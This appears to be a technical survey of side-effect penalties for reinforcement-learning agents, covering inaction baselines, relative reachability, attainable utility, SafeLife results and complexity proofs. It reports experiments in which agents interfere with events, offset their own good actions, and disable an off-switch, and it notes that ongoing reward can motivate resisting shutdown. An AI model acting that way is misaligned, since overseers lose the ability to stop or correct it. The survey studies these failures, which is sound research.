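If an idle car can slide to any cell of the puddle grid, there are $225^2 = 50{,}625$ pairs of cells. With eight actions, the flat transition table grows from 405,000 entries to about 20.5 billion.

The planner needs these pairs only if the agent can watch the simulated run. If it can't, the actual run gives it no information about the simulated one, because their random draws are independent. Let $p_t(s')$ be the probability that inaction leads to $s'$ by time $t$. The expected penalty is then proportional to

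$$\sum_{s'} p_t(s')\, d(s_t; s')$$

This depends only on the current state and the time, so a clock is again enough. The designer must also compute the probabilities $p_t$, which are 9,225 numbers for 41 times and 225 cells.

Both versions handle chance events badly. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose the distance is 1 if the vase is whole in one state and broken in the other. With a separately simulated run, an agent that does nothing is penalized in 18% of runs, because the accident happens in exactly one of the two runs with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$. With the average, the distance is 0.1 while the vase is whole and 0.9 once it is broken. An agent that sees the person about to knock over the vase can keep the distance 0.8 lower by stepping in, which gives it the incentive to interfere that the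 inaction baseline was supposed to remove.

Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent's run with inaction under the same chance events. If the person was going to knock over the vase in this run, the baseline vase should break too. To write this down, let $g(s,a,\omega)$ be the next state, where $\omega$ stands for everything that chance decides at that step. The baseline then follows $s'_{t+1} = g(s'_t,\varnothing,\omega_t)$ with the same draws as the actual run. If the agent can observe every draw, it can update $s'$ exactly, and pairs of states are again sufficient. Usually it observes only the states, and several draws may fit what it saw. The most it can keep is then a belief $b_t(s')$, the probability of each baseline state given the history:

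$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{s'} b_t(s')\,\Pr\big[\,g(s',\varnothing,\omega)=u' \;\big|\; g(s_t,a_t,\omega)=s_{t+1}\big]$$

Suppose the agent has put the vase in a cupboard as part of its task, and the person keeps visiting. The room no longer shows whether a visit would have ended in an accident. After $k$ visits, the baseline vase is broken with probability $1 - 0.9^k$, which passes one half at the seventh visit. The room looks the same after every visit, so the agent has to count them. A count is enough here, but in general the belief is a list of $N$ probabilities, and the number of different lists can grow with the length of the run.

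The transition probabilities do not determine the belief about the counterfactual. If a car slips 10% of the time whether it moves or stands still, the same patch of ice may be responsible in both cases, or the two kinds of slip may be unrelated. These two possibilities have different counterfactuals but the same transition table $T$. In a simulator, a designer can replay the run with the same random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues write that it is unclear how to do this anywhere else.

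### Comparison with skipping the last action

Turner and colleagues (2019) introduced a baseline that needs no memory. Their stepwise inaction baseline follows the agent's actual run up to the last step and replaces only the last action with the no-op. The expected penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$c(s,a) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(u;u')\big], \qquad u \sim T(s,a,\cdot),\quad u' \sim T(s,\varnothing,\cdot)$$

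Both branches start from the known state $s$, so the penalty depends only on $s$ and $a$, and the original MDP is sufficient. This also holds when the two branches share their chance events, because the expectation then averages over a single shared draw.

However, a comparison after one step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the broken vase belongs to the baseline. The remedy is an inaction rollout: the agent simulates doing nothing from both $u$ and $u'$, and compares what happens. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at one later time step. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) compare them at all later steps. For any quantity $V$ of interest, such as how easily the agent could still reach a certain state, they use the rollout value

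$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V\big(s^{(k)}\big)$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction from $s$.

The rollouts also depend only on $s$ and $a$, so the penalty remains Markovian, but it costs more to compute. The planners in Turner and colleagues' experiments have five actions and roll each one out until time step 9, which takes up to 45 simulated steps for the first decision alone. In a deterministic world a table can replace the repeated simulation. If $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ under inaction, the definition gives

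$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V(s) + \gamma\, RV(I(s))$$

and one stored number per state is enough for each quantity $V$. With chance events, the recursion needs an average over the possible next states. In either case someone needs a model that predicts the results of inaction, and both papers supply a perfect one for their rollouts.

### Measures of lost options

A plain distance counts a box moved to one side the same as a box stuck in a corner. Other measures look at what the agent could still do afterwards. They use the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$,

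$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. At $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting there. The unreachability measure, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, asks only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred.

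Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues (2018) proposed to correct this, averages the loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

In Krakovna and colleagues' example with two vases, the world has four states, and breaking one vase puts two of them out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. With $n$ vases, $2^{n-k}$ of the $2^n$ states are still reachable after $k$ breakages, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the distance from the intact state is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first vase adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second adds 1/4 and the tenth adds 1/1024, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is barely larger than for breaking ten. They propose giving some states more weight than others, which could change this.

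The reachability table has an entry for every pair of states, 50,625 for the puddle grid. These entries are fixed properties of the world that the penalty formula looks up, not a record the agent updates during its run, so they are different from the pairs $(s,s')$ in the augmented model. A designer who combines relative reachability with a simulated inaction run needs the table for the distances and the pairs for planning. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is intractable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states.

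Attainable utility preservation replaces the target states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\ldots,R_k$. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward that the agent could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Turner and colleagues (2019) define the agent's reward as

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

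The idea is that if an action leaves the agent equally able to pursue many arbitrary goals, it probably also preserves the agent's ability to pursue the goal the designer intended. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards and gives $\lambda$ a clear upper limit. If reaching the goal ends the run, every auxiliary value drops to zero, and the fraction equals 1. The penalty then reduces a goal reward of 1 to $1-\lambda$, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes.

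The penalty depends only on the current state and action once the $Q_i$ have converged. While the agent is still learning them, its reward keeps changing, but Turner and colleagues prove that standard Q-learning still converges. Storing the $k$ auxiliary functions takes $k \times N \times M$ entries for $N$ states and $M$ actions. For the puddle grid with a no-op as the ninth action, 30 functions need 60,750 entries, more than the reachability table. In larger worlds they need far fewer. If the state also records which of 20 objects are broken, the auxiliary tables have about 64 billion entries, compared with about 56 quadrillion for the reachability table. Relative reachability is close to a special case with one auxiliary function per state, so the saving comes from using far fewer functions than states. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, five random functions were enough.

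Krakovna and colleagues (2020) derive a similar measure from the thought that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. A future task $i$ asks the agent to reach a goal state $g_i$ and occurs with probability $F(i)$. The agent's extra reward in state $s$ is

$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from $s$ to $g_i$ under the best policy, and $D(s)$ is 1 if the run has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. This version needs no memory, but it rewards the agent for keeping options open that would have closed without it. In a two-state example, the world moves irreversibly from $x_0$ to $x_1$ unless the agent prevents it. The agent gains by preventing the move whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, and if both goals are equally likely, this holds for every discount factor above zero.

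To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues replace $N_i(s)$ with $\max(N_i(s), N_i(s'))$, where $s'$ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent then gets no credit for reaching a goal faster than it could from $s'$. They prove that in a deterministic world, no policy earns more of the extra reward than inaction does, and that the extra reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. But the reward now depends on $s'$, so the agent again needs a clock or a pair of states.

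### Interference, offsetting and delayed effects

Designers choose baselines mainly for the behaviour each one produces, although the starting state and stepwise inaction need the least memory. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) tested every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures on small gridworlds, using a learning agent that stores its values in a table. Each result is an average over 20 random seeds, scaled so that 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 is the best possible.

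In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its own goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Agents penalized with either relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. They took the dish away because the eaten sushi would have counted as a change. This behavior is called interference. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, and both inaction baselines led to nearly optimal results.

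Another grid rewards the agent for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the baseline of inaction since the start penalizes the agent for the intact vase at every remaining step. If 15 steps remain and the penalty is 1 per step, leaving the vase alone adds a penalty of 15, while putting it back on the belt adds a penalty only for the few steps until it breaks. With discounted relative reachability, the agent did put it back, a behavior called offsetting, and scored 0. The stepwise baseline avoided offsetting with every deviation measure, because it counts the rescue only once, when the agent earns the reward. In a third grid, where the agent has to push a box out of its way, the agent scored 0 with the unreachability measure under all three baselines, because both pushes are irreversible, though only one leaves the box stuck in a corner.

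For each grid and penalty, the experimenters tried eight values of the penalty weight $\beta$ and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. A designer who could compute that measure would not need an impact penalty, so the successes show only that a suitable weight exists. The failures are strong evidence because none of the eight weights prevented them.

Turner and colleagues (2019) changed one design choice at a time. Their full method, with a stepwise inaction baseline, rollouts and absolute differences, produced the best outcome on all five grids. When the baseline was inaction since the start, the method failed only in the vase rescue. When the baseline was the starting state, it failed in two grids. In one of these, which tests interference, the agent stopped a pallet that would otherwise have reached a person.

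The other failure concerned an off-switch that ends the run unless the agent disables it within two steps. The agent leaves the switch alone only if its penalty uses both rollouts and absolute differences. A penalty that counts only losses in attainable utility doesn't deter the agent, because disabling the switch raises its attainable utility. Without rollouts, the penalty is too small, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch one step later. Turner and colleagues calculate that the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown gives $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

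The memoryless baseline looked best on these results. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) then argued for returning to inaction since the start. In their example, an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default, so walking away adds no penalty and closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier one. If the penalty uses absolute differences, closing the door adds a further penalty because it changes what would otherwise happen. With inaction since the start, the vase is intact in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

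Their experiments compare the future-task reward with a reward for being able to return to the starting state ("reversibility"). The table gives the average number of unwanted events per run, counting interference in the sushi grid and side effects in the others. In this vase grid, the vase stands on the shortest path. In the two coin grids, the agent can trap two or three boxes while it collects coins.

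| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 coins | 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

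Here the experimenters chose the largest penalty weight that still let the agent complete its task, which a designer could do in practice. The exact method already runs out of memory with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that estimates the value of any goal from any state fits in memory, but it fails to prevent about a third of the side effects in that grid.

The sushi grid is the only one of the five where anything moves by itself. In the others, inaction leaves the starting state unchanged, so the baseline needs no memory. None of the grids contains a delayed effect like the open door, and none involves chance. The case for returning to a baseline that needs memory therefore rests on the door example and the proof for deterministic worlds. The experiments do not show how much harder that memory makes planning in a larger problem.

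### Attainable utility in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper says that relative reachability and attainable utility both need further research before they can work in large, changing worlds. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), most earlier tests had used simple grids where a table of values was enough.

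Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, scaled attainable utility up to these worlds, which have billions of states. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones, and the task reward does not account for green patterns the agent may destroy on the way. Neural networks replace the tables, and a single auxiliary reward function replaces the set. During the first 100,000 steps, the agent moves at random while a network learns to compress the agent's observations into one number, which becomes the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learns the values $Q_1$ for this reward. It then learns the task for 3.9 million steps, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.001 to 0.1. The $Q_1$ values stay fixed during this last stage, so the penalty does not shift as the agent learns.

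The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with those that would have existed if the world had developed without the agent. The experimenters evaluate the agent against a baseline of inaction since the start, which the simulator can compute afterwards, but they train it with the stepwise penalty, which takes less computation. The table compares the trained agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

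| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | higher | 27.8% |
| Create grey cells, many green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells, random spawning of yellow cells | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

A simpler agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. In the three tasks without random spawning, it did about as well as attainable utility, or better, on side effects, but it earned less reward. With random spawning, it usually earned no reward and moved erratically, so the starting state was an adequate baseline only when the environment did not change on its own.

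The penalty added a modest amount of computation, raising each trial from 6 GPU-hours to about 8. But Turner and colleagues (2020) tested the agents on the eight environments used for training, and the results varied between sets of environments. In a separate sweep of settings, side effects tended to increase with the number of training environments, although the penalised agents still caused fewer than the unpenalised ones. Four or eight auxiliary functions worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers because more functions had helped in the small gridworlds.

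### Objections to inaction as a baseline

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that doing nothing is not always safe. A car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing, so a penalty for departing from that outcome discourages the agent from preventing the crash. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) had already acknowledged this problem, using the example of a car on a winding road. Since the default at every moment is a crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggested a better default, such as following the road, but noted that it is hard to define one for all tasks. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue instead that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default, and that bad default outcomes are not the agent's side effects. That answer works for a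 robot in a room that would be fine without it, but not for a driver, whose inaction causes the crash.

A better default policy does not necessarily need more memory. The counts above hold for any default policy that chooses its action from the current state alone. Both "do nothing" and "follow the road" meet this condition, so with either one the stepwise version needs no memory and the deterministic version needs only a clock.

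Offsetting is harder to resolve. Closing the door is desirable and putting the vase back on the belt is not, yet in both cases the agent undoes the effect of its own earlier action. Lindner and colleagues observe that inaction since the start encourages both and stepwise inaction encourages neither. The 2020 paper's answer is to keep inaction since the start and to write the task reward so that it pays for every state in which the task is complete, such as every step with an intact vase. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this:

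- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects that come after the task.
- Some tasks have no clear point of completion.
- An agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

They conclude that the field needs a new baseline. Any baseline that distinguishes the door from the vase would probably have to record which of the agent's earlier changes were part of the task, which would require more memory than keeping track of time.

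Their remaining objection concerns worlds where small disturbances grow. If every movement eventually changes the weather, every action takes the agent far from the baseline. The agent then does nothing if the penalty's weight is high, and the penalty no longer prevents serious harm if the weight is low. The SafeLife results partly answer this objection. The Game of Life is chaotic and the agent disturbs patterns just by approaching them, but it still completed tasks with fewer side effects. The results also support the objection, because when Turner and colleagues (2020) raised the final $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values still it stopped moving.

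### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use the same baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* chooses stepwise inaction because, as Turner and colleagues argued in 2019, it counts each action once and never penalises doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the idea as a reference level for judging how well an agent performs rather than how much it changes.

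Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, change both the values in the attainable-utility penalty and its weight. Any scoring function can take the place of the $Q_i$, including a smaller model's rating of an action, so nobody has to solve an auxiliary planning problem first. The weight is no longer constant. After each step with loss $\ell_t$, between 0 and 1, it becomes

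$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the average loss that the user accepts and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty for an action still compares it only with a default action in the same state, but the weight now carries history. If every loss is 0 or 1 and $\alpha$ is 1/4, then after $t$ steps with $f$ losses the weight is $\lambda_0 + \frac{\eta}{4}(4f - t)$, which contains the same running value $4f - t$ as the rule about driving fast through puddles on more than 25% of a route. Overman and Bayati need no augmented model, because their agent picks the best action under the current weight and does not plan ahead for how the weight will change. A planner that did would have to add the weight to its state.

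## Proofs that planning becomes hard

The augmented model for a once-per-object penalty doubles in size with every object, but a better planner might find the least damaging route quickly without building that model. Complexity theorists rule this out with a reduction, which rewrites a problem that researchers already believe to be hard as a side-effect problem. Any fast planner would then also solve the original problem fast.

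### A row of gates

Suppose a robot has to pass $m$ gates in a fixed order. Each gate lies between two objects and is so narrow that the robot must hit one of them, but it can choose which. An object can stand beside several gates, as a long cable might. The first hit on an object breaks it and carries a penalty of 1, and later hits on it do no further harm.

Without the penalty, planning is trivial because every sequence of choices gets the robot through the gates in $m$ steps. The model is flat, with $m+1$ states, two actions at each gate and no chance events.

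Now draw a graph with a vertex for each object and an edge for each gate, joining the two objects beside it. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that contains at least one end of every edge. Routes and covers correspond in both directions:

1. On any route, the robot hits one of the two objects at every gate. The set of broken objects therefore contains an end of every edge, so it is a vertex cover.
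2. Given any vertex cover $C$, the robot can hit an object in $C$ at every gate. It then breaks nothing outside $C$, so the damage is at most $|C|$.

The first step shows that no route does less damage than the smallest cover has vertices, and the second that some route does no more:

$$\min_{\text{routes } \rho} D(\rho) = \min_{\text{vertex covers } C} |C|$$

Here $D(\rho)$ is the number of different objects broken on the route $\rho$. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most $k$ vertices is NP-complete. Rewriting the graph as a row of gates takes hardly longer than reading it, so planning with a once-per-object penalty is NP-hard, even in a flat, deterministic model. The gate problem is also in NP, because a proposed route can be checked by counting the broken objects.

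The smallest interesting case is a triangle, with objects A, B and C and gates between A and B, B and C, and C and A. There are eight routes:

| Objects hit at the three gates | Hits | Objects broken |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 3 |
| A, B, A | 3 | 2 |
| A, C, A | 3 | 2 |
| A, C, C | 3 | 2 |
| B, B, A | 3 | 2 |
| B, B, C | 3 | 2 |
| B, C, C | 3 | 2 |

A penalty of 1 per hit gives every route a total of 3, so it doesn't separate the two bad routes from the six good ones. Varying the penalty by gate and object doesn't help. The eight routes form four pairs, where the two routes in a pair make opposite choices at every gate. Each pair contains each of the six possible hits exactly once, so any per-step penalty gives all four pairs the same total. But the true damage adds up to 6 for the pair formed by the first two routes in the table, and to 4 for every other pair.

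The best policy in this problem is hard to find, even though it is a fixed choice at each gate, which takes $m$ bits to write down and needs no memory to follow.

Finding a nearly optimal route can also be hard, because a route that does at most $c$ times the least damage yields a vertex cover at most $c$ times the smallest. Dinur and Safra proved in 2005 that finding a vertex cover within a factor of 1.36 of the smallest is NP-hard. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee damage within 36% of the minimum. If the unique games conjecture holds, the same is true of every factor below 2. A factor of 2 is easy to guarantee, but only because each gate offers two choices. If gates can have any number of ways through, the problem becomes the hitting set problem. Unless P equals NP, the best factor a polynomial-time planner can guarantee then grows with the logarithm of the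 number of gates.

### Gates with chance events

Planning with the same penalty is even harder when chance is involved. The standard PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether a formula such as "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$ there is a $z$ with…" is true. The variables are true or false, and the rest of the formula is a list of clauses. Each clause lists three alternatives, such as "$x$, or not $y$, or $z$", and at least one must hold.

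In the side-effect problem built from the formula, each variable has two objects, one for "true" and one for "false". The robot first passes the variables in order. At a "there is" variable it chooses which of the two objects to break, and at a "for every" variable a coin toss decides. The robot then passes one gate for each clause. Each gate has three ways through, each beside one of the objects that would make the clause true.

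With $n$ variables, the robot breaks $n$ objects before it reaches the clauses, so every run has a penalty of at least $n$. It gets through a clause gate without further damage exactly when one of the three objects is already broken, that is, when its choices and the coin tosses have made the clause true. A policy with an expected penalty of $n$ must therefore satisfy every clause however the coins fall, and such a policy exists exactly when the formula is true. Deciding whether the expected penalty can be as low as $n$ is PSPACE-hard, even though the world is still a flat model with few states.

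For runs of polynomial length, the problem is also in PSPACE, because an algorithm can explore the tree of choices and coin tosses one branch at a time. Unlike the deterministic robot, this robot needs memory to act well, because the right choice for $z$ may depend on the coin toss for $y$.

### Large models of easy problems

A penalty can require a very large memory and still be easy to plan with. Suppose a corridor has 20 vases on the left, 20 lamps on the right, and 400 gates, one for each vase-lamp pair. The first 20 gates pair each vase with a different lamp. After passing them, the robot could have broken any of 1,048,576 sets of objects. As in the grid with breakable objects, each set needs its own memory value because the robot can still hit any of the vases later.

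The least damage is still easy to compute. When all edges run between two groups of vertices, the smallest vertex cover has as many vertices as the largest set of edges that share no endpoints (König's theorem). Algorithms can find both sets in polynomial time. In the corridor, the least damage is 20, which the robot achieves by breaking all the vases and no lamps.

An augmented model that is small enough to write out in polynomial time proves that a problem is tractable. One that is exponentially large proves nothing either way. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, treat the size of the model and the hardness of the problem as two separate results. Their agent has no task and should spread its visits over the states as evenly as possible within a single run. The measure is the entropy

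$$H(d_h) = -\sum_s d_h(s)\log d_h(s)$$

where $d_h(s)$ is the share of the run's $T$ steps that the agent spends in state $s$. An agent standing between two rooms should enter the one it has not yet explored, so it needs its history. If the objective instead averages the visits over many runs before taking the entropy, a Markovian policy that chooses rooms at random does equally well.

An augmented model with a separate state for every history has on the order of $S^T$ states, where $S$ is the number of original states. Mutti and colleagues' argument shows only that this particular translation is too long, although they conclude that no reduction to ordinary MDP planning exists. A shorter translation is sometimes available, because the entropy depends only on how often the agent has visited each state, not on the order of visits. One of their test problems, with three states and nine steps,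 has 19,683 possible state sequences but at most 55 combinations of visit counts. For any fixed number of states, the number of combinations grows only polynomially in $T$.

They prove NP-hardness separately, starting from 3SAT, the question of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given list of three-part clauses. One step of their proof sketch turns the best history-dependent policy into a Markovian one that visits each state equally often on average. The new policy may group those visits into runs differently, and the objective depends on that grouping, so the step needs more argument than the sketch gives. NP-hardness also follows without this step. If every action has one outcome and the run has $S$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states, the entropy reaches its maximum of $\log S$ exactly when the agent visits every state once. Deciding whether a network has a route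 that visits every point exactly once is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete.

Exploring states evenly is not a side effect, so the theorem applies to side-effect penalties only by analogy. But planning is hard here for the same reason as with the gates, because the value of a visit depends on whether the agent has been there before.

### What counts as the input

The table lists the main published results on planning, which differ in the objective and in how the problem is written down. A run or plan is "short" if its number of steps is polynomial in the length of the input.

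| Question | Input | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected total reward | Flat MDP | P-complete |
| Reach a goal with a given probability | Factored MDP | EXPTIME-complete; PSPACE-complete for short plans |
| Reach a goal when every action has one outcome | Factored model | PSPACE-complete; NP-complete for short plans |
| Satisfy a temporal-logic formula with a given probability | Flat MDP and formula | Complete for doubly exponential time |
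| Keep total cost within a budget with a given probability | Flat MDP, costs in binary | EXPTIME-complete; PSPACE-complete without cycles |
| Limit the variance of total reward | Flat MDP with a time limit | NP-hard |
| Visit states evenly in one run | Flat MDP with a time limit | NP-hard |

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) contains the first result, which implies that planning with a side-effect penalty is tractable if the augmented model can be written out in polynomial time. This covers the puddle count. It also covers most of the impact measures, provided that the world is a flat model and the time limit is not exponentially long. A clock or a simulated run of inaction enlarges such a model only polynomially, and the reachabilities and auxiliary values in the penalties are themselves solutions of flat MDPs. These penalties can take a lot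 of computation, but they are not hard in the sense of complexity theory.

The same paper shows that planning becomes PSPACE-complete when the agent observes the state only partly. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis add that, most likely, no agent can carry out an optimal policy efficiently in this setting, however much computation went into preparing it. This matters for harm that the robot can't see, such as a vase that may have fallen behind it, and for the baseline that shares its chance events with the actual run, because the agent has to maintain a belief about a state it never observes. The theorem describes the general problem, so a particular hidden harm may be easier to plan around.

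Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that deciding whether a successful plan exists in a factored model is EXPTIME-complete. He also showed that translating between several notations for such models lengthens the description by at most a polynomial factor, so switching among them does not make the problem easier. The problem is this hard even without a side-effect penalty, because the features can represent a computer's memory while the actions carry out its steps. The planner then has to work out what the computer does.

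A once-per-object penalty therefore takes planning in a flat model from P to NP-hard, or to PSPACE-hard with chance events. In a factored model, it only adds a feature per object, and the problem stays in the same complexity class. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in their *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, also found that complexity varies with representation and policy type, but more widely, from highly parallelisable classes to exponential space.

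### Hardness without chance

Classical planning usually describes a problem in STRIPS, a notation in which each action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that it makes true or false. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two positive preconditions and two effects.

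Bylander's algorithm needs little working memory. To check whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from one state to another, it tries every halfway state and checks each half the same way. With $n$ features, a shortest plan can have almost $2^n$ steps, but halving reduces it to single steps after $n$ rounds. The algorithm therefore stores only about $n$ states at a time, though it may take exponential time. To prove that planning is also at least as hard as any problem solvable with limited memory, Bylander encodes each step of a limited-memory computer as an action.

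One of Bylander's restricted cases contains the gate problem. Each object has an action with no precondition that makes "this object is broken" true. Each gate has two actions, one for each object beside it, which require that object to be broken and make it true that the robot has passed the gate. The goal is to have passed all $m$ gates. A plan that breaks $k$ objects then has $m+k$ steps, so the shortest plan breaks the fewest objects. Every action has at most one precondition and one effect, all of them positive. Under these restrictions it is easy to find a plan, but Bylander proves that finding the shortest one is NP-hard, because the planner has to choose the smallest set of subgoals that serves all the goals.

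In this encoding, the state records which objects are broken, and every action has a fixed cost of 1. Adding this history to the state makes the penalty fully Markovian, so standard methods apply, but the problem is exactly as hard as before.

At least one of Bylander's cases is still open. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS1 1* that planning with one precondition and one effect per action, either of which may be negative, is NP-hard, but that its exact complexity is unknown.

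Bylander's main theorem also applies to impact measures in factored worlds. The unreachability penalty depends on whether a plan exists for returning to the baseline state, so computing the penalty for a single step can be PSPACE-hard, even before any planning for the task begins. Relative reachability requires such a check for every state.

Other measures depend on what someone else can still achieve. Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, study the hostile version, in which a leader acts first and tries to make a follower's goal as costly as possible. Without a limit on plan length, this problem is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. For short plans it is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, because the leader needs a plan after which every follower plan is expensive or fails. In their proof,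 the leader sets some variables of a formula and the follower tries to set the rest so that the formula is false.

A considerate agent faces an easier problem because it only aims to leave the follower with some low-cost plan. This problem is in NP, since an algorithm can check a proposed pair of short plans, one for each agent, in polynomial time. The problem takes the harder form again if the penalty also counts gains, as attainable utility preservation does, because confirming that another goal has not become reachable at lower cost requires ruling out every lower-cost plan. Behnke and Steinmetz prove nothing about impact measures, so this comparison only suggests where extra hardness could come from.

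### Penalties written as formulas

In 1995, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis studied the problem of deciding whether some policy for a flat MDP satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic, the counterpart of LTLf for infinite runs, with at least a given probability. They proved that this problem is complete for doubly exponential time, the class of problems solvable in time $2^{2^{p(n)}}$ for some polynomial $p$. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this does not depend on any unproved assumption.

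The theorem applies directly to side effects that a designer describes by such a formula, because keeping the probability of harm below 5% is the same as satisfying the negated formula with a probability above 95%. Planning is hard because a short formula can refer to exponentially many things, and the agent may have to remember any subset of them. The rule against ending in a room visited before is an example on finite runs. When events are random, a policy must handle every set of visited rooms that could arise.

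The doubly exponential growth in running time comes from the length of the formula. For any fixed formula, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the MDP, so a designer can use one short rule in ever larger worlds without causing doubly exponential growth. Past-tense formulas have a better worst case because the size of their augmented models is at most singly exponential in the formula's length, though some rules take much longer to write in the past tense.

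### Damage budgets and variance

Minimising the expected total of per-step damage is an ordinary MDP problem, but users may care more about a limit, for instance that total damage stays below €10,000 with a probability of 95%. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) analyses this kind of objective. In its model, each transition has a non-negative whole-number cost, and the question is whether some policy reaches the target with a total cost $x$ that satisfies a condition such as $x \le B$ with at least a given probability. Conditions can be combined, so a mild side effect in the navigation task of Low and colleagues (two or three steps in the dirty zone) can be written as $x \le 3$ and not $x \le 1$. The theorem therefore applies unchanged to a cap on a single category of side effects.

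The problem is EXPTIME-complete in general, and PSPACE-complete if a run can never return to an earlier state. The hardness depends on writing the numbers in binary. If the possible damage at successive steps is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, you can tell from the total exactly which steps did damage. A total with 20 binary digits can therefore hold as much information as 20 yes-or-no features. A budget of €10,000 is a million cents, which takes 20 binary digits to write. If the car from the puddle example had to track its damage up to that limit, its 450 states would become about 450 million.

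A planner never needs to distinguish totals above $B$, so the running time is polynomial in $B$ and exponential only in the number of digits in $B$. Penalties that count events up to a small threshold, such as the puddle penalty, are therefore easy. The hardness that Haase and Kiefer prove arises only when the budget is very large compared with the length of the written problem.

Some of the difficulty remains even when the policy is fixed. If the model has no cycles, comparing the policy's probability of staying within budget with a threshold is complete for PP, a class that contains NP. A designer therefore cannot always check a finished policy exactly in reasonable time. But simulating many runs gives a good estimate, which is enough unless the probability is very close to the threshold.

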